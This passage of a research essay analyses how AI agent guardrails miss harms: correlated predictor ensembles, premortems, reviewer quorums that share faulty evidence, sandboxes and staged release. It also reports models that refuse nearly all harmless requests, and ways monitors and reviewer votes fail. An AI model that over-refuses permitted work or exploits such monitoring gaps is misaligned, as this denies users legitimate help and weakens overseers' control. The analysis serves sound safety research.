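Choosing a good combination of existing models takes fewer resources than training new ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that for true-or-false questions, the most accurate models form the best ensemble if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more information than a more accurate one.

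The selection method adds models one at a time, each time picking the one that adds the most information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, it did better than choosing the most accurate models. In one medical example, three of four models from different families gave the right answer, while most of a more accurate group of GPT models got it wrong.

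Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how much error remains with an unlimited number of models. If each has accuracy $a$ and the hidden scores behind every pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, as in the Gaussian copula that Chen used, the error rate under the best possible combining rule approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80 per cent accurate, this limit is about 12 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.6 per cent at 0.25. Models with only 75 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.25 have a limit of 8.9 per cent, so they beat the more accurate but more correlated group. These limits may be too optimistic, since the same kind of copula underestimated the all-wrong rate in Chen's data.

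Selection also requires questions with known answers, and it can only account for errors that show up on those questions. If no test case includes the loss of a hospital's only copy, two predictors that would both miss it can still look like an ideal pair.

### What a different but weaker predictor costs

The predictors that differ most from the leading models are often less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 per cent. On a second dataset, about response safety, the mixed group did best, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent for those three.

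Bugaud's results show a similar trade-off. On 2.5 per cent of the questions in the main benchmark, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it, often because five related models made the same mistake. Giving each family of models one vote raised accuracy on these questions from 0 to 26 per cent. But it gave weak families more influence, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a group of easy questions that made up almost half the benchmark. Over the whole benchmark, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

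If an ensemble blocks any action that even one member flags as dangerous, the other members can't overrule a weak predictor as they could in a vote. Each new member can therefore catch more disasters but can also block more safe actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 would be disastrous. The existing ensemble blocks 12 of the disasters and 100 of the safe actions. The designer can add either a strong predictor that resembles the existing ones or a weaker one that makes different errors.

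| Added predictor | Further disasters blocked | Further safe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked per disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 1 of 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Weaker but different | 4 of 8 | 494 | about 124 |

The weaker predictor catches four times as many of the remaining disasters, but it also blocks 5 per cent of the safe actions that the ensemble would have allowed. If each blocked safe action loses 10 units, preventing a disaster this way loses about 1,235 units, compared with 200 for the similar predictor. The weaker predictor would be worth using to prevent a loss of 10,000 units, but not a loss of 1,000, such as the hospital's records.

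If a person reviews the flagged actions, a false alarm takes only the time needed to check it. If each check counts as 1 unit, the weaker predictor's total falls to about 125 units per disaster, including the checks on the disasters themselves. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise a disaster.

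## Can adversarial questioning bring out an outcome that every predictor left out?

A designer who cannot find predictors with different blind spots can question the existing ones adversarially, asking them to look for faults in a plan or forecast rather than only predict what will happen. Whether this works depends on what information a model has. A language model's training data probably includes the fact that an old backup is sometimes the only copy of something, even if the model leaves this out when asked what deleting old backups will do. The right question may bring that possibility out. But no question can get the model to establish whether this hospital has a second copy, because that fact is in neither its training data nor the proposal.

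### Knowledge that a plain question leaves unused

Models often store facts that do not appear in their answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the right answer is often among the candidates it rates as likely. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, for some questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong answer when given the options. When a model has this kind of knowledge about a harm, showing it a checklist that includes the harm may work better than repeatedly asking it for ideas.

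Call each question a probe, and let $q$ be the chance that one probe brings out the omitted outcome. The chance that $K$ independent probes find it is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-q)^K$$

If $q$ is 10 per cent, 30 probes find the outcome 96 per cent of the time. If $q$ is 0.1 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 probes, and if $q$ is zero, no number of probes will find the outcome.

A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, so $q$ is rarely exactly zero. But if the outcome appears once in a billion answers, among many made-up outcomes that are just as unlikely, nobody has a reason to take it more seriously than the rest.

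In practice, a designer faces a mixture of harms. Suppose that the model lacks the relevant knowledge for a share $\pi$ of the harms it overlooks, and that $q$ is the same for all the others. The share still missing after $K$ probes is

$$\pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)^K$$

If $\pi$ is 30 per cent and $q$ is 10 per cent, the share of harms left undiscovered is 54 per cent after 10 probes, 33 per cent after 30, and 30 per cent after 100. Further probes hardly help, just as adding models did not remove the exam questions that all of them failed. If 100 probes find nothing, the action may be safe, or the model may lack the information needed to identify the danger.

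Since probes cost money, a designer also has to decide which actions to probe more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies a similar choice. It uses similarities between prompts to rank the ones that have not failed so far by how likely they are to fail under heavier sampling.

### Assuming that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people or models imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. They can't answer "no", as they could if asked whether the plan might go wrong.

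To use a premortem with a consequence predictor, the designer describes the proposed action, states that it turned out to be a serious mistake, and asks for several different causes. The designer then uses a separate prompt to ask how likely and how harmful each cause is, because the premortem requires the model to treat the failure as certain. After that, the designer adds the new scenarios to the predictor's list and recalculates the score. If the premortem reveals the loss of the records and the predictor assigns that loss its true 2 per cent chance and full harm, the score for deletion falls from 10 to −10.

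Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, built a similar step into the way models write answers. Before replying, the model lists ways its reply could do harm, works out the consequences of each, and sets itself constraints. The researchers tested this on 2,652 harmful requests in finance, law and medicine. Three language models judged how harmful the replies were, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for three small models:

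| Instructions | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 3.22 |
| Reason step by step | 3.21 |
| Be safe | 2.62 |
| List harms, analyse them, set constraints | 2.19 |

Naming specific harms therefore helped more than extra reasoning or a general warning. But the judges rated the replies, not the lists, so the test does not show how many harms the models would otherwise have overlooked.

The benefit may not come from thinking about failure. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model to list harms before answering and another to list positive goals. The two were equally safe, but both refused 98 per cent of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, and a model that refuses nearly everything looks safe whatever it lists first. With a different model, further training by reinforcement learning gave a false refusal rate of 36 per cent, or 32 per cent when the training penalised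 refusing safe requests.

*SIMMER* (2026) studies a task closer to predicting the consequences of actions. GPT-5.4 wrote plans for 100 tasks, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that added structured checks for what could go wrong. The checks reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan, including 0.58 latent failures, which do not show up immediately. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.35) from an average of 0.55. Questions asked in advance can therefore prevent some irreversible mistakes, but about two thirds remained.

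### Rewarding someone else for finding the omission

A model that reviews its own forecast may miss a harm for the same reason it missed it the first time. A designer can instead give the forecast to a second model and reward it for each severe harm it finds that the first model omitted. The second model reads the action and the list of predicted consequences and proposes an addition. A judge then decides whether the proposed harm is realistic, severe and missing from the list.

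The judge is the weak point of adversarial questioning. If the judge is also a language model, the questioning model can earn rewards for harms that only sound plausible, and the judge may dismiss the same real danger that the predictors overlooked. The reward is more reliable when someone can check whether the claim is true.

In *Beat the Machine*, an older method, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find a model's unknown mistakes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) reports that people queried the model with cases they thought it might get wrong and earned money for each mistake it made with high confidence. People can also contribute knowledge that no model has. For example, a hospital's records clerk might remember that the second copies of some files were lost years ago.

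*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an automated way to choose which cases to check. In one test, a model had learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which every dog was black and no cat was. It then confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search method first groups pictures with similar features and confidence scores. It checks one picture from each group against the true label, then returns more often to groups where it finds mistakes. It soon concentrated on white and brown dogs and mostly ignored white cats.

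This requires a source of true labels and mistakes that cluster in groups the available features can distinguish. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that without such features, no method can do better than blind search. In the hospital, dangerous and safe deletion requests can look alike, so finding one dangerous request would not help find the next.

### Can a model name what its forecast depends on?

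Asking a model for weak points in advance works best if it can identify which assumptions its forecast will rest on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events. They define a crux as a question on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

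For each game, a model read all the scouting reports and named the cruxes it expected, meaning the questions on which forecasts would differ. The same model also made nine separate forecasts from those reports and compared every pair to find the actual cruxes. The researchers grouped cruxes with the same meaning and counted the groups that contained both expected and actual ones.

Only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained both expected and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the two labels at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent. An overlap below the shuffled figure means that the expected and actual cruxes tend to be about different things. Before one game, for example, the model's expected crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an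 earlier match. The prompts for naming cruxes in advance included a premortem. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap between the observed and shuffled figures by about a third but did not raise the overlap.

Comparing complete forecasts revealed more cruxes. The number of distinct cruxes per game rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and was still growing. A designer who wants to know what a forecast depends on should therefore ask the model and also run the forecast many times.

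The study used mostly small models, and it counted every crux equally, so some of the missed ones may have been trivial. In the Metaculus test, the model that named cruxes in advance did not have the search results that the forecasts were based on. A more basic limitation for shared blind spots is that the method finds cruxes by looking for disagreement. If all nine forecasts leave out the same player's injury, the method won't identify it as a crux.

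### Why average accuracy can hide a benefit

A premortem does not seem to improve ordinary forecasts much. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 37 variations of a plain forecasting prompt on 100 questions with four models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

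With the premortem prompt, the model had to imagine that a year had passed and explain how the event had come about, then explain how it had failed to happen. This prompt changed the score by −0.008, well within chance. A simpler analysis gave −0.013, which was also not significant after correcting for the number of prompts. In a second study, a prompt that combined the premortem with other imagined scenarios changed the score by +0.004, also within chance.

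This test could not have detected a method that helps only with rare disasters. If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecast is $\hat p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (\hat p - p)^2$$

For the lost records, $p$ is 0.02. A predictor that leaves them out has an expected score of 0.0200, and one that gives the correct probability has 0.0196. The improvement is 0.0004, a twentieth of a change that the study could not distinguish from chance. But using the correct probability changes the value of the deletion by 20 units and reverses the decision. If only one question in 100 concerned such a disaster, the average score would improve by 0.000004.

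A logarithmic score is more sensitive to omissions than the Brier score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A predictor that puts the chance of losing the records at one in a million has an expected logarithmic score of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the correct forecast. The Brier scores of the two forecasts differ by only 2 per cent.

The forecasting study therefore doesn't show whether premortems reveal rare harms. A direct test would run premortems on past actions, including some that ended badly in ways a plain forecast had missed. It would measure how many of those outcomes the premortems find, and how many false alarms they raise about actions that ended well.

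### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Repeating a question is slow when the answer of interest is rare. Importance sampling draws answers from a second model that gives the rare answer more often, then corrects for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a request.

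They made an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which means shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. The unsafe version then wrote $k$ answers, and a judge model marked each answer $x_i$ as harmful, $h(x_i)=1$, or not, $h(x_i)=0$. If $p(x_i)$ is the original model's probability of writing that answer and $s(x_i)$ is the steered model's, the estimate is

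$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the steered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/100. The method requires that the steered model can produce any answer the original can. It matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Asking a model the same question many times can bring out answers that it rarely gives. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent of them. Rephrasing one request, without any trick to get round the safety training, raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Varying a probe's wording may therefore find more than repeating it, although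 this experiment measured harmful answers and not the ability to foresee harm.

A designer could steer a consequence predictor towards pessimism and collect the disasters it describes. These would be useful suggestions, but the weighted estimate, like a count of disasters in simulated runs, would only show how often the original predictor produces a disaster, not how often one really happens.

The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, and a mistaken judge distorts the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that do not reason at length before answering.

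### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Another approach estimates the worst case from cases already observed. An evaluator scores each test input by how close it brings the model to failure, then plots the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. On a suitable scale, the points often lie near a straight line, which the evaluator can extend to forecast the highest score among a much larger number of inputs.

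Schwarzer and Niekum tried this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), using real user prompts marked as toxic. The score depended on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to show a large error, the probability was about 60 times as high as predicted.

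The line fails when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to obey a dangerous request. A test with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. If scores on common prompts reveal little about the rare ones, a forecaster that sees only common prompts can't predict the worst case.

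For predicted consequences, the result depends on what the evaluator uses as scores. If it uses the predictors' own estimates of harm, deleting the backups gets a low score and doesn't affect the line. If it uses recorded losses, the line describes real events but can still miss a kind of disaster absent from the records.

Schwarzer and Niekum made a model's failures easier to forecast by fine-tuning the model until its worst scores followed a straight line. In one test, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. The method works because the developer controls the model that fails, so it can't be applied to disasters in the outside world, which nobody can adjust this way.

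### Putting probabilities on a long list of harms

A model that has to explain why a plan failed will produce explanations for safe plans too. Suppose it lists 50 disasters for an action, each causing 1,000 units of harm, and the predictor cautiously gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. The expected loss is 50 units, far more than deleting or moving the files is worth. If every option except doing nothing gets a list like this, the agent will do nothing.

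The designer can set the total probability first, so that the penalty doesn't grow with the length of the list. If records show that one deletion in 500 ends in a severe loss, the 50 disasters and an "other" category share a probability of 0.2 per cent. The total should come from records where possible, because the predictors may all misjudge it. The designer also has to make sure that "other" gets a large enough share, since people in the fault-tree experiments gave it far too little.

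If there are no records, asking for a frequency may help a little. Of the 37 prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested, the one that asked how often an event happens among similar cases improved the Brier score most, by 0.014 in the main analysis (not significant) and 0.019 in the simpler one (significant).

An alarm should then raise the probability only as far as it distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions would be disastrous, with a loss of 1,000 units each, and that questioning raises an alarm about 16 of the 20. The value of an alarm depends on how many safe actions also get one:

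| Safe actions with an alarm | Total alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Expected loss after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | 14% | 138 |
| 10% | 1,014 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 30% | 3,010 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 0.2% | 2 |

If each action is worth 10 units, blocking it after an alarm makes sense when 10 per cent of safe actions get alarms, but not when 30 per cent do. At 80 per cent, safe actions get alarms as often as dangerous ones, so a penalty based on alarms would be useless.

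One way to reduce false alarms is to limit how many problems a reviewer can raise. *PreFlect* (2026) has a reviewer criticise an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and tells the reviewer to flag at most two critical errors that will cause failure. This instruction suits ordinary mistakes, but a reviewer that follows it would probably leave out a disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening. Ranking harms by probability times damage would be more likely to keep it. Longer lists of harms do not always help, though. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of harmful paths a model had to consider from 1 to 11, a model with 32 billion parameters was safest with 2 to 5, and one with 72 billion was safest with 5 to 9.

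An alarm can also be useful without an accurate probability if it is specific enough to check. If the alarm is "these files may be the only copy," the hospital's staff can look for other copies before they allow the deletion. "Data loss is possible" is less useful because it applies to every deletion.

Questioning does not remove the pressure that training puts on the predictors. In the earlier storage example, an agent that chose among 1,000 candidates picked a harmful one 63 per cent of the time. If questioning exposes nine tenths of the harmful candidates, the figure falls to 9.5 per cent. With 10,000 candidates, it returns to 63 per cent, and the harmful actions the agent picks are those that questioning failed to expose.

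## Can checks outside the predictors catch what all of them miss?

A program that searches the hospital's other servers can check whether a backup has a second copy, which questioning the predictors cannot settle. The search is an external anchor because its mistakes have different causes from the predictors' mistakes. It may miss a copy if a server is offline or someone has renamed a file, but neither problem depends on what language models have read about backups.

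Even a highly accurate check isn't external if it misses the same disasters as the ensemble. It adds nothing, just like an added predictor with the same blind spots.

### Measuring the shared error with two anchors

The predictors' scores can't reveal the error they share, so a designer who wants to know its size needs an outside measure of the truth. Such measures usually contain noise of their own. Let $z = \bar R - r^*$ be the error in the ensemble's mean score, and let the outside measure be $y_1 = r^* + \eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is its noise. If the noise is independent of the predictors' errors, then

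$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R - y_1) = \mathrm{Var}(z - \eta_1) = \mathrm{Var}(z) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta_1)$$

The designer subtracts the same $y_1$ from every predictor's score, so its noise enters every apparent error equally and looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab remove it with a second measure, $y_2 = r^* + \eta_2$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R - y_1,\; \bar R - y_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(z - \eta_1,\; z - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

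In the earlier ensemble of five predictors with mostly shared error, the variance of the mean's error was 9.2. Estimating it with a single measure that has a noise variance of 4 would give 13.2, because the estimate would include the noise. Using two such measures gives the correct 9.2. Based on the predictors' disagreement, individual errors account for 0.2 of the 9.2, which leaves 9 for the shared error.

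The last step of the formula requires that each measure's noise averages zero, that it is uncorrelated with the predictors' errors, and that the two measures' noise is uncorrelated. The true variance is 9.2 in every row of this table:

| The two measures | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Meet all the conditions | 9.2 |
| Share noise with each other, with a variance of 4 | 13.2 |
| Contain half of the predictors' shared error | 2.45 |
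| Contain all of the predictors' shared error | 0.2 |

The last two rows are the dangerous cases because the ensemble looks much better than it is. Using two more language models as the measures risks this. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge model. When they compared two judge models from different families, the judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests. Two noisy measures of the same quality should agree somewhat, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended requests. They confirmed the two-anchor formula only on simulated data, where the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625.

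The estimate is also an average over actions, so it does not show which ones the predictors overrate, and it can miss rare errors. In the storage example, one action in 1,000 causes a loss that every predictor overlooks. A sample of 160 actions, the number in Afrin and Shihab's audit of maths problems, would contain no such action 85 per cent of the time. The estimated error would then be zero, even with perfect measures.

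### Detecting unfamiliar actions

A novelty detector compares each new input with past data and raises an alarm if the two are too different. It doesn't have to predict any harm. In a common design, a neural network first turns the input into a list of numbers called features. From the training data, the designer calculates the average features $\mu_k$ of each known category and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary together. A new input with features $f$ gets the score

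$$d = \min_k\,(f-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu_k)$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest category. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. The detector raises an alarm if $d$ is above a threshold.

The main objection is that a detector can't respond to something its features don't represent. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that successful image detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In one of their tests, images from known categories strongly activated about ten features on average, and images from new categories about six. Blurring a known object also removes familiar features, so it should look new under this hypothesis. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the detector's AUC for telling known categories from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54,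 close to chance.

Dietterich and Guyer also expect a detector to miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the usual features. A request to delete old backups likewise consists only of familiar parts. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from combining several detectors unless the detectors learn different features.

Later work found information that these detectors had missed. In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) added a second score for the parts of an image that the network's explanation leaves out, which reduced missed anomalies by up to 40 per cent on difficult benchmarks. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that a network's features often register something new, but that small weights in the last layer suppress it. For one category, the usual score averaged 8.96 for real members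 and 8.14 for unknown objects that the network confused with them. A score that also used the suppressed features separated the two groups much more clearly, averaging 0.65 and 0.37.

These methods still work only if the new thing leaves some trace in the input or the features. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, proposed testing for such a trace by training a classifier on the features of both known and new categories. No real detector has examples of the new categories, so this test shows roughly how well any detector could do with those features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ran such a test on four image networks and found that even this classifier could not fully separate known from new images in difficult datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which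 may be too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do better.

In their simplest example, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and a distance-based detector had an AUC of only 0.54. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves an extreme version of this, in which features that keep only what the training task requires contain no information about anything independent of that task.

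Detectors built for AI agents do fairly well at spotting bad plans, which is a different job from predicting a plan's consequences. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small network to recognise plans that don't suit the task or have a faulty structure. On balanced test sets it achieved F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94, compared with at most 0.69 for standard methods that learn without labels. (F1 combines the share of bad plans caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models struggle to recognise abnormal runs, such as those with endless loops or invented settings for tools. But deleting old backups is a sensible, well-formed plan for freeing storage, so a detector of this kind has no basis for flagging it.

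If the input lacks the relevant fact, the remedy is to measure something new. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) gives the example of clinics that have no CT scanner and record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on their records can't distinguish lung cancer as a third disease. The paper's method tries several additional measurements on a sample of patients and keeps the one that most improves the model's predictions. For the hospital's servers, the useful measurement would be the number of other copies of each file. However, the method looks for new measurements only if the model performs badly, and it assumes that confident predictions are correct. Predictors with a shared blind spot are confidently wrong, so something else has to prompt the search.

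### Trying the action in a sandbox

A sandbox is a separate copy of a system in which an agent can carry out an action without affecting the real one. This replaces a forecast of the immediate result with an observation. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested it in the digital office tasks. Before each action that the guardrail had to check, it ran the action in a copy of the current state, applied the available safety rules to the result and used this in place of the language model's forecast. The table gives scores out of 100, first for following the rules and then for completing the task:

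| Agent's model | No guardrail | Guardrail with forecasts | Guardrail with sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

The sandbox clearly beat the forecasts for Gemini, but not for the other two models, and violations remained in all three cases. The researchers explain that verifying one action does not make the whole run safe, because the agent's later decisions may conflict with what the test showed. Since the guardrail tests later actions too, its safety rules or its blocking rule probably also missed some violations. The scores do not show how much each problem contributed.

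In the hospital, the deletion would probably pass a simple sandbox test. The files would disappear from the copied server, every program would keep running, and the loss would show only when a doctor asked for one of the records. A better test would calculate a fingerprint of every file's contents and list the deleted files that have no remaining copy. This would catch the loss even if nobody had thought of patient records. But the test would need access to all the hospital's storage. With access to only one server, it would flag nearly every deletion.

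Sandboxes are also less useful when the outcome depends on how people respond. An engineer can copy a server, but not the customers who will act on an agent's advice, so the sandbox would need a model to simulate them. That model may have the same blind spots as the predictors.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Designers can record each predictor's forecast and later compare it with the outcome. This comparison can expose an error that all the predictors share, because the real outcome does not depend on their forecasts. Incident reports supply outcomes from past use. A staged release supplies outcomes from a few places first, and the designer expands the agent's use if nothing goes wrong.

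Outside checks need many cases to catch a shared error about a rare loss. Suppose an action causes a severe loss once in 10,000 times, while every predictor puts the chance at one in a million. By the rule of three, a check would need about 30,000 observed cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss. A single loss would then be strong evidence against the predictors, because their estimate implies only a 3 per cent chance of any loss in that many cases. Estimating the rate to within about 20 per cent would take roughly 100 losses, or a million cases.

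A staged release can therefore look safe for a long time:

| Stage | Actions | Chance of at least one loss | Average number of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 4 | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The first three stages have a 33 per cent chance of passing without a loss. In that case, the designer would expand to the fourth stage, where ten losses are expected unless someone stops the release early.

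Delay makes this worse. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each loss takes 180 days to discover, it will have caused about 18 losses before anyone notices the first. Staff who can't find a record may also fail to link its absence to a deletion six months earlier. If they report only one loss in ten, the number of cases needed rises from 30,000 to 300,000.

The comparison has a more basic problem with irreversible harms, because it can only reveal a harm that has already happened. That may be acceptable if the first loss is small and the designer can learn from it how to prevent the rest, but not if one loss is a catastrophe or the same mistake happens in many places at once.

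Checking for dangerous conditions takes far fewer cases than waiting for harm. If 2 per cent of proposed deletions involve an only copy, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such deletion, and staff can find it before anything is lost. Someone must first think to look for other copies, perhaps because of an incident at another hospital. The sample should also come from the actions that the policy proposes now, since training may have moved the policy towards actions that were rare in older records.

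### Separate judges with the same evidence

Adding reviewers does not help if they all rely on the same faulty information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky changes to computer systems. In one test, three reviewers voted on 450 unsafe changes, each of which needed two approvals to go ahead. The group approved 0.4 per cent of the changes when its information was sound, and 99.6 per cent when all three reviewers received the same faulty observation.

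The vote even did slightly worse than a single reviewer would have. Each reviewer had a 94 per cent chance of believing the faulty observation, so the chance that at least two of the three believed it was

$$3 \times 0.94^2 - 2 \times 0.94^3 \approx 0.99$$

In most cases where one reviewer was right, the other two outvoted it.

He and Yu then varied the reviewers and their evidence separately. With separate evidence, the fault affected only one of three sources:

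| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe changes approved, two of three votes | Approved, all three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The reviewers were random draws in a simulation, not real language models, so the results follow from the assumptions that He and Yu built in. The comparison left out mistakes that all copies of one model would make, so it doesn't show that one model is as good as three. Its lesson is that an ensemble needs separate evidence as well as separate reviewers. He and Yu have also prepared 120 tasks for testing real models. In one, a monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using a copy of a database, while network traffic and the database's status report show that it is in use.

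Separate evidence also makes disagreement more informative. With the same model, the reviewers in the simulation disagreed in 26 per cent of cases when they shared evidence and in 91 per cent when they had separate evidence. An uncertainty penalty could then detect the problem. At the hospital, one predictor could read the agent's proposal, another a list of all stored files, and a third the log of who has opened them.

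Sources that look separate may have a common origin, as when two reports draw on the same database. He and Yu therefore find the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. They prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this number if the required number of votes stays the same. The count includes only faults the designer has listed, so an unknown common source can make a group look safer than it is.

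### Limits on size and irreversibility

A designer can also limit an agent's actions without predicting any particular harm. The agent might have to keep deleted files for 90 days, delete no more than a certain number a day, or ask a person before it does anything permanent. These limits, like the reversibility-based allowance for a flawed model, work even if nobody has thought of patient records, but they also prevent some useful work.

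Suppose the hospital bans permanent deletion, so the agent has to move the files to cheaper storage. Moving them is worth 5 units. Deleting them is worth 10 units minus 1,000 times the chance that they are the only copy. The ban is therefore better than allowing deletion if that chance is above 0.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the ban improves the result by 15 units per action. If second copies always exist, it reduces the result by 5 units, half of the 10 that deletion would be worth.

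A 90-day waiting period preserves more of that value if people notice mistakes quickly. Suppose storage during the wait subtracts 1 unit and staff would discover 80 per cent of the missing records in time to restore them. The expected loss falls from 20 units to 4, so deletion is worth 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 units, the same as moving the files. If staff would discover only 20 per cent in time, deletion is worth −7 units. This limit is therefore less effective when harms appear late, as is comparison with outcomes.

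A cap on the number of actions limits how much damage builds up before someone notices, though it does not make any single action safer. Take the agent that causes a loss once in 10,000 actions, with each loss discovered after 180 days. Cutting its work from 1,000 actions a day to 100 reduces the losses in that time from 18 to about 2, but gives up nine tenths of the work. If each action is worth 10 units, the cap gives up 100,000 units for every loss it prevents, so it makes sense only against very large losses. The cap also has to count the total across all copies of the agent, or they could carry out a large deletion as many small ones.

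Small actions can be irreversible too. One ordinary command can publish a report that contains personal identifiers, and the disclosure can't be undone once people have read it. A list of forbidden commands will probably miss some cases like this. Allowing only commands that engineers have shown to be reversible is safer, but it blocks more harmless work. In the test with reversed forecasts from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, for example, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for task completion.
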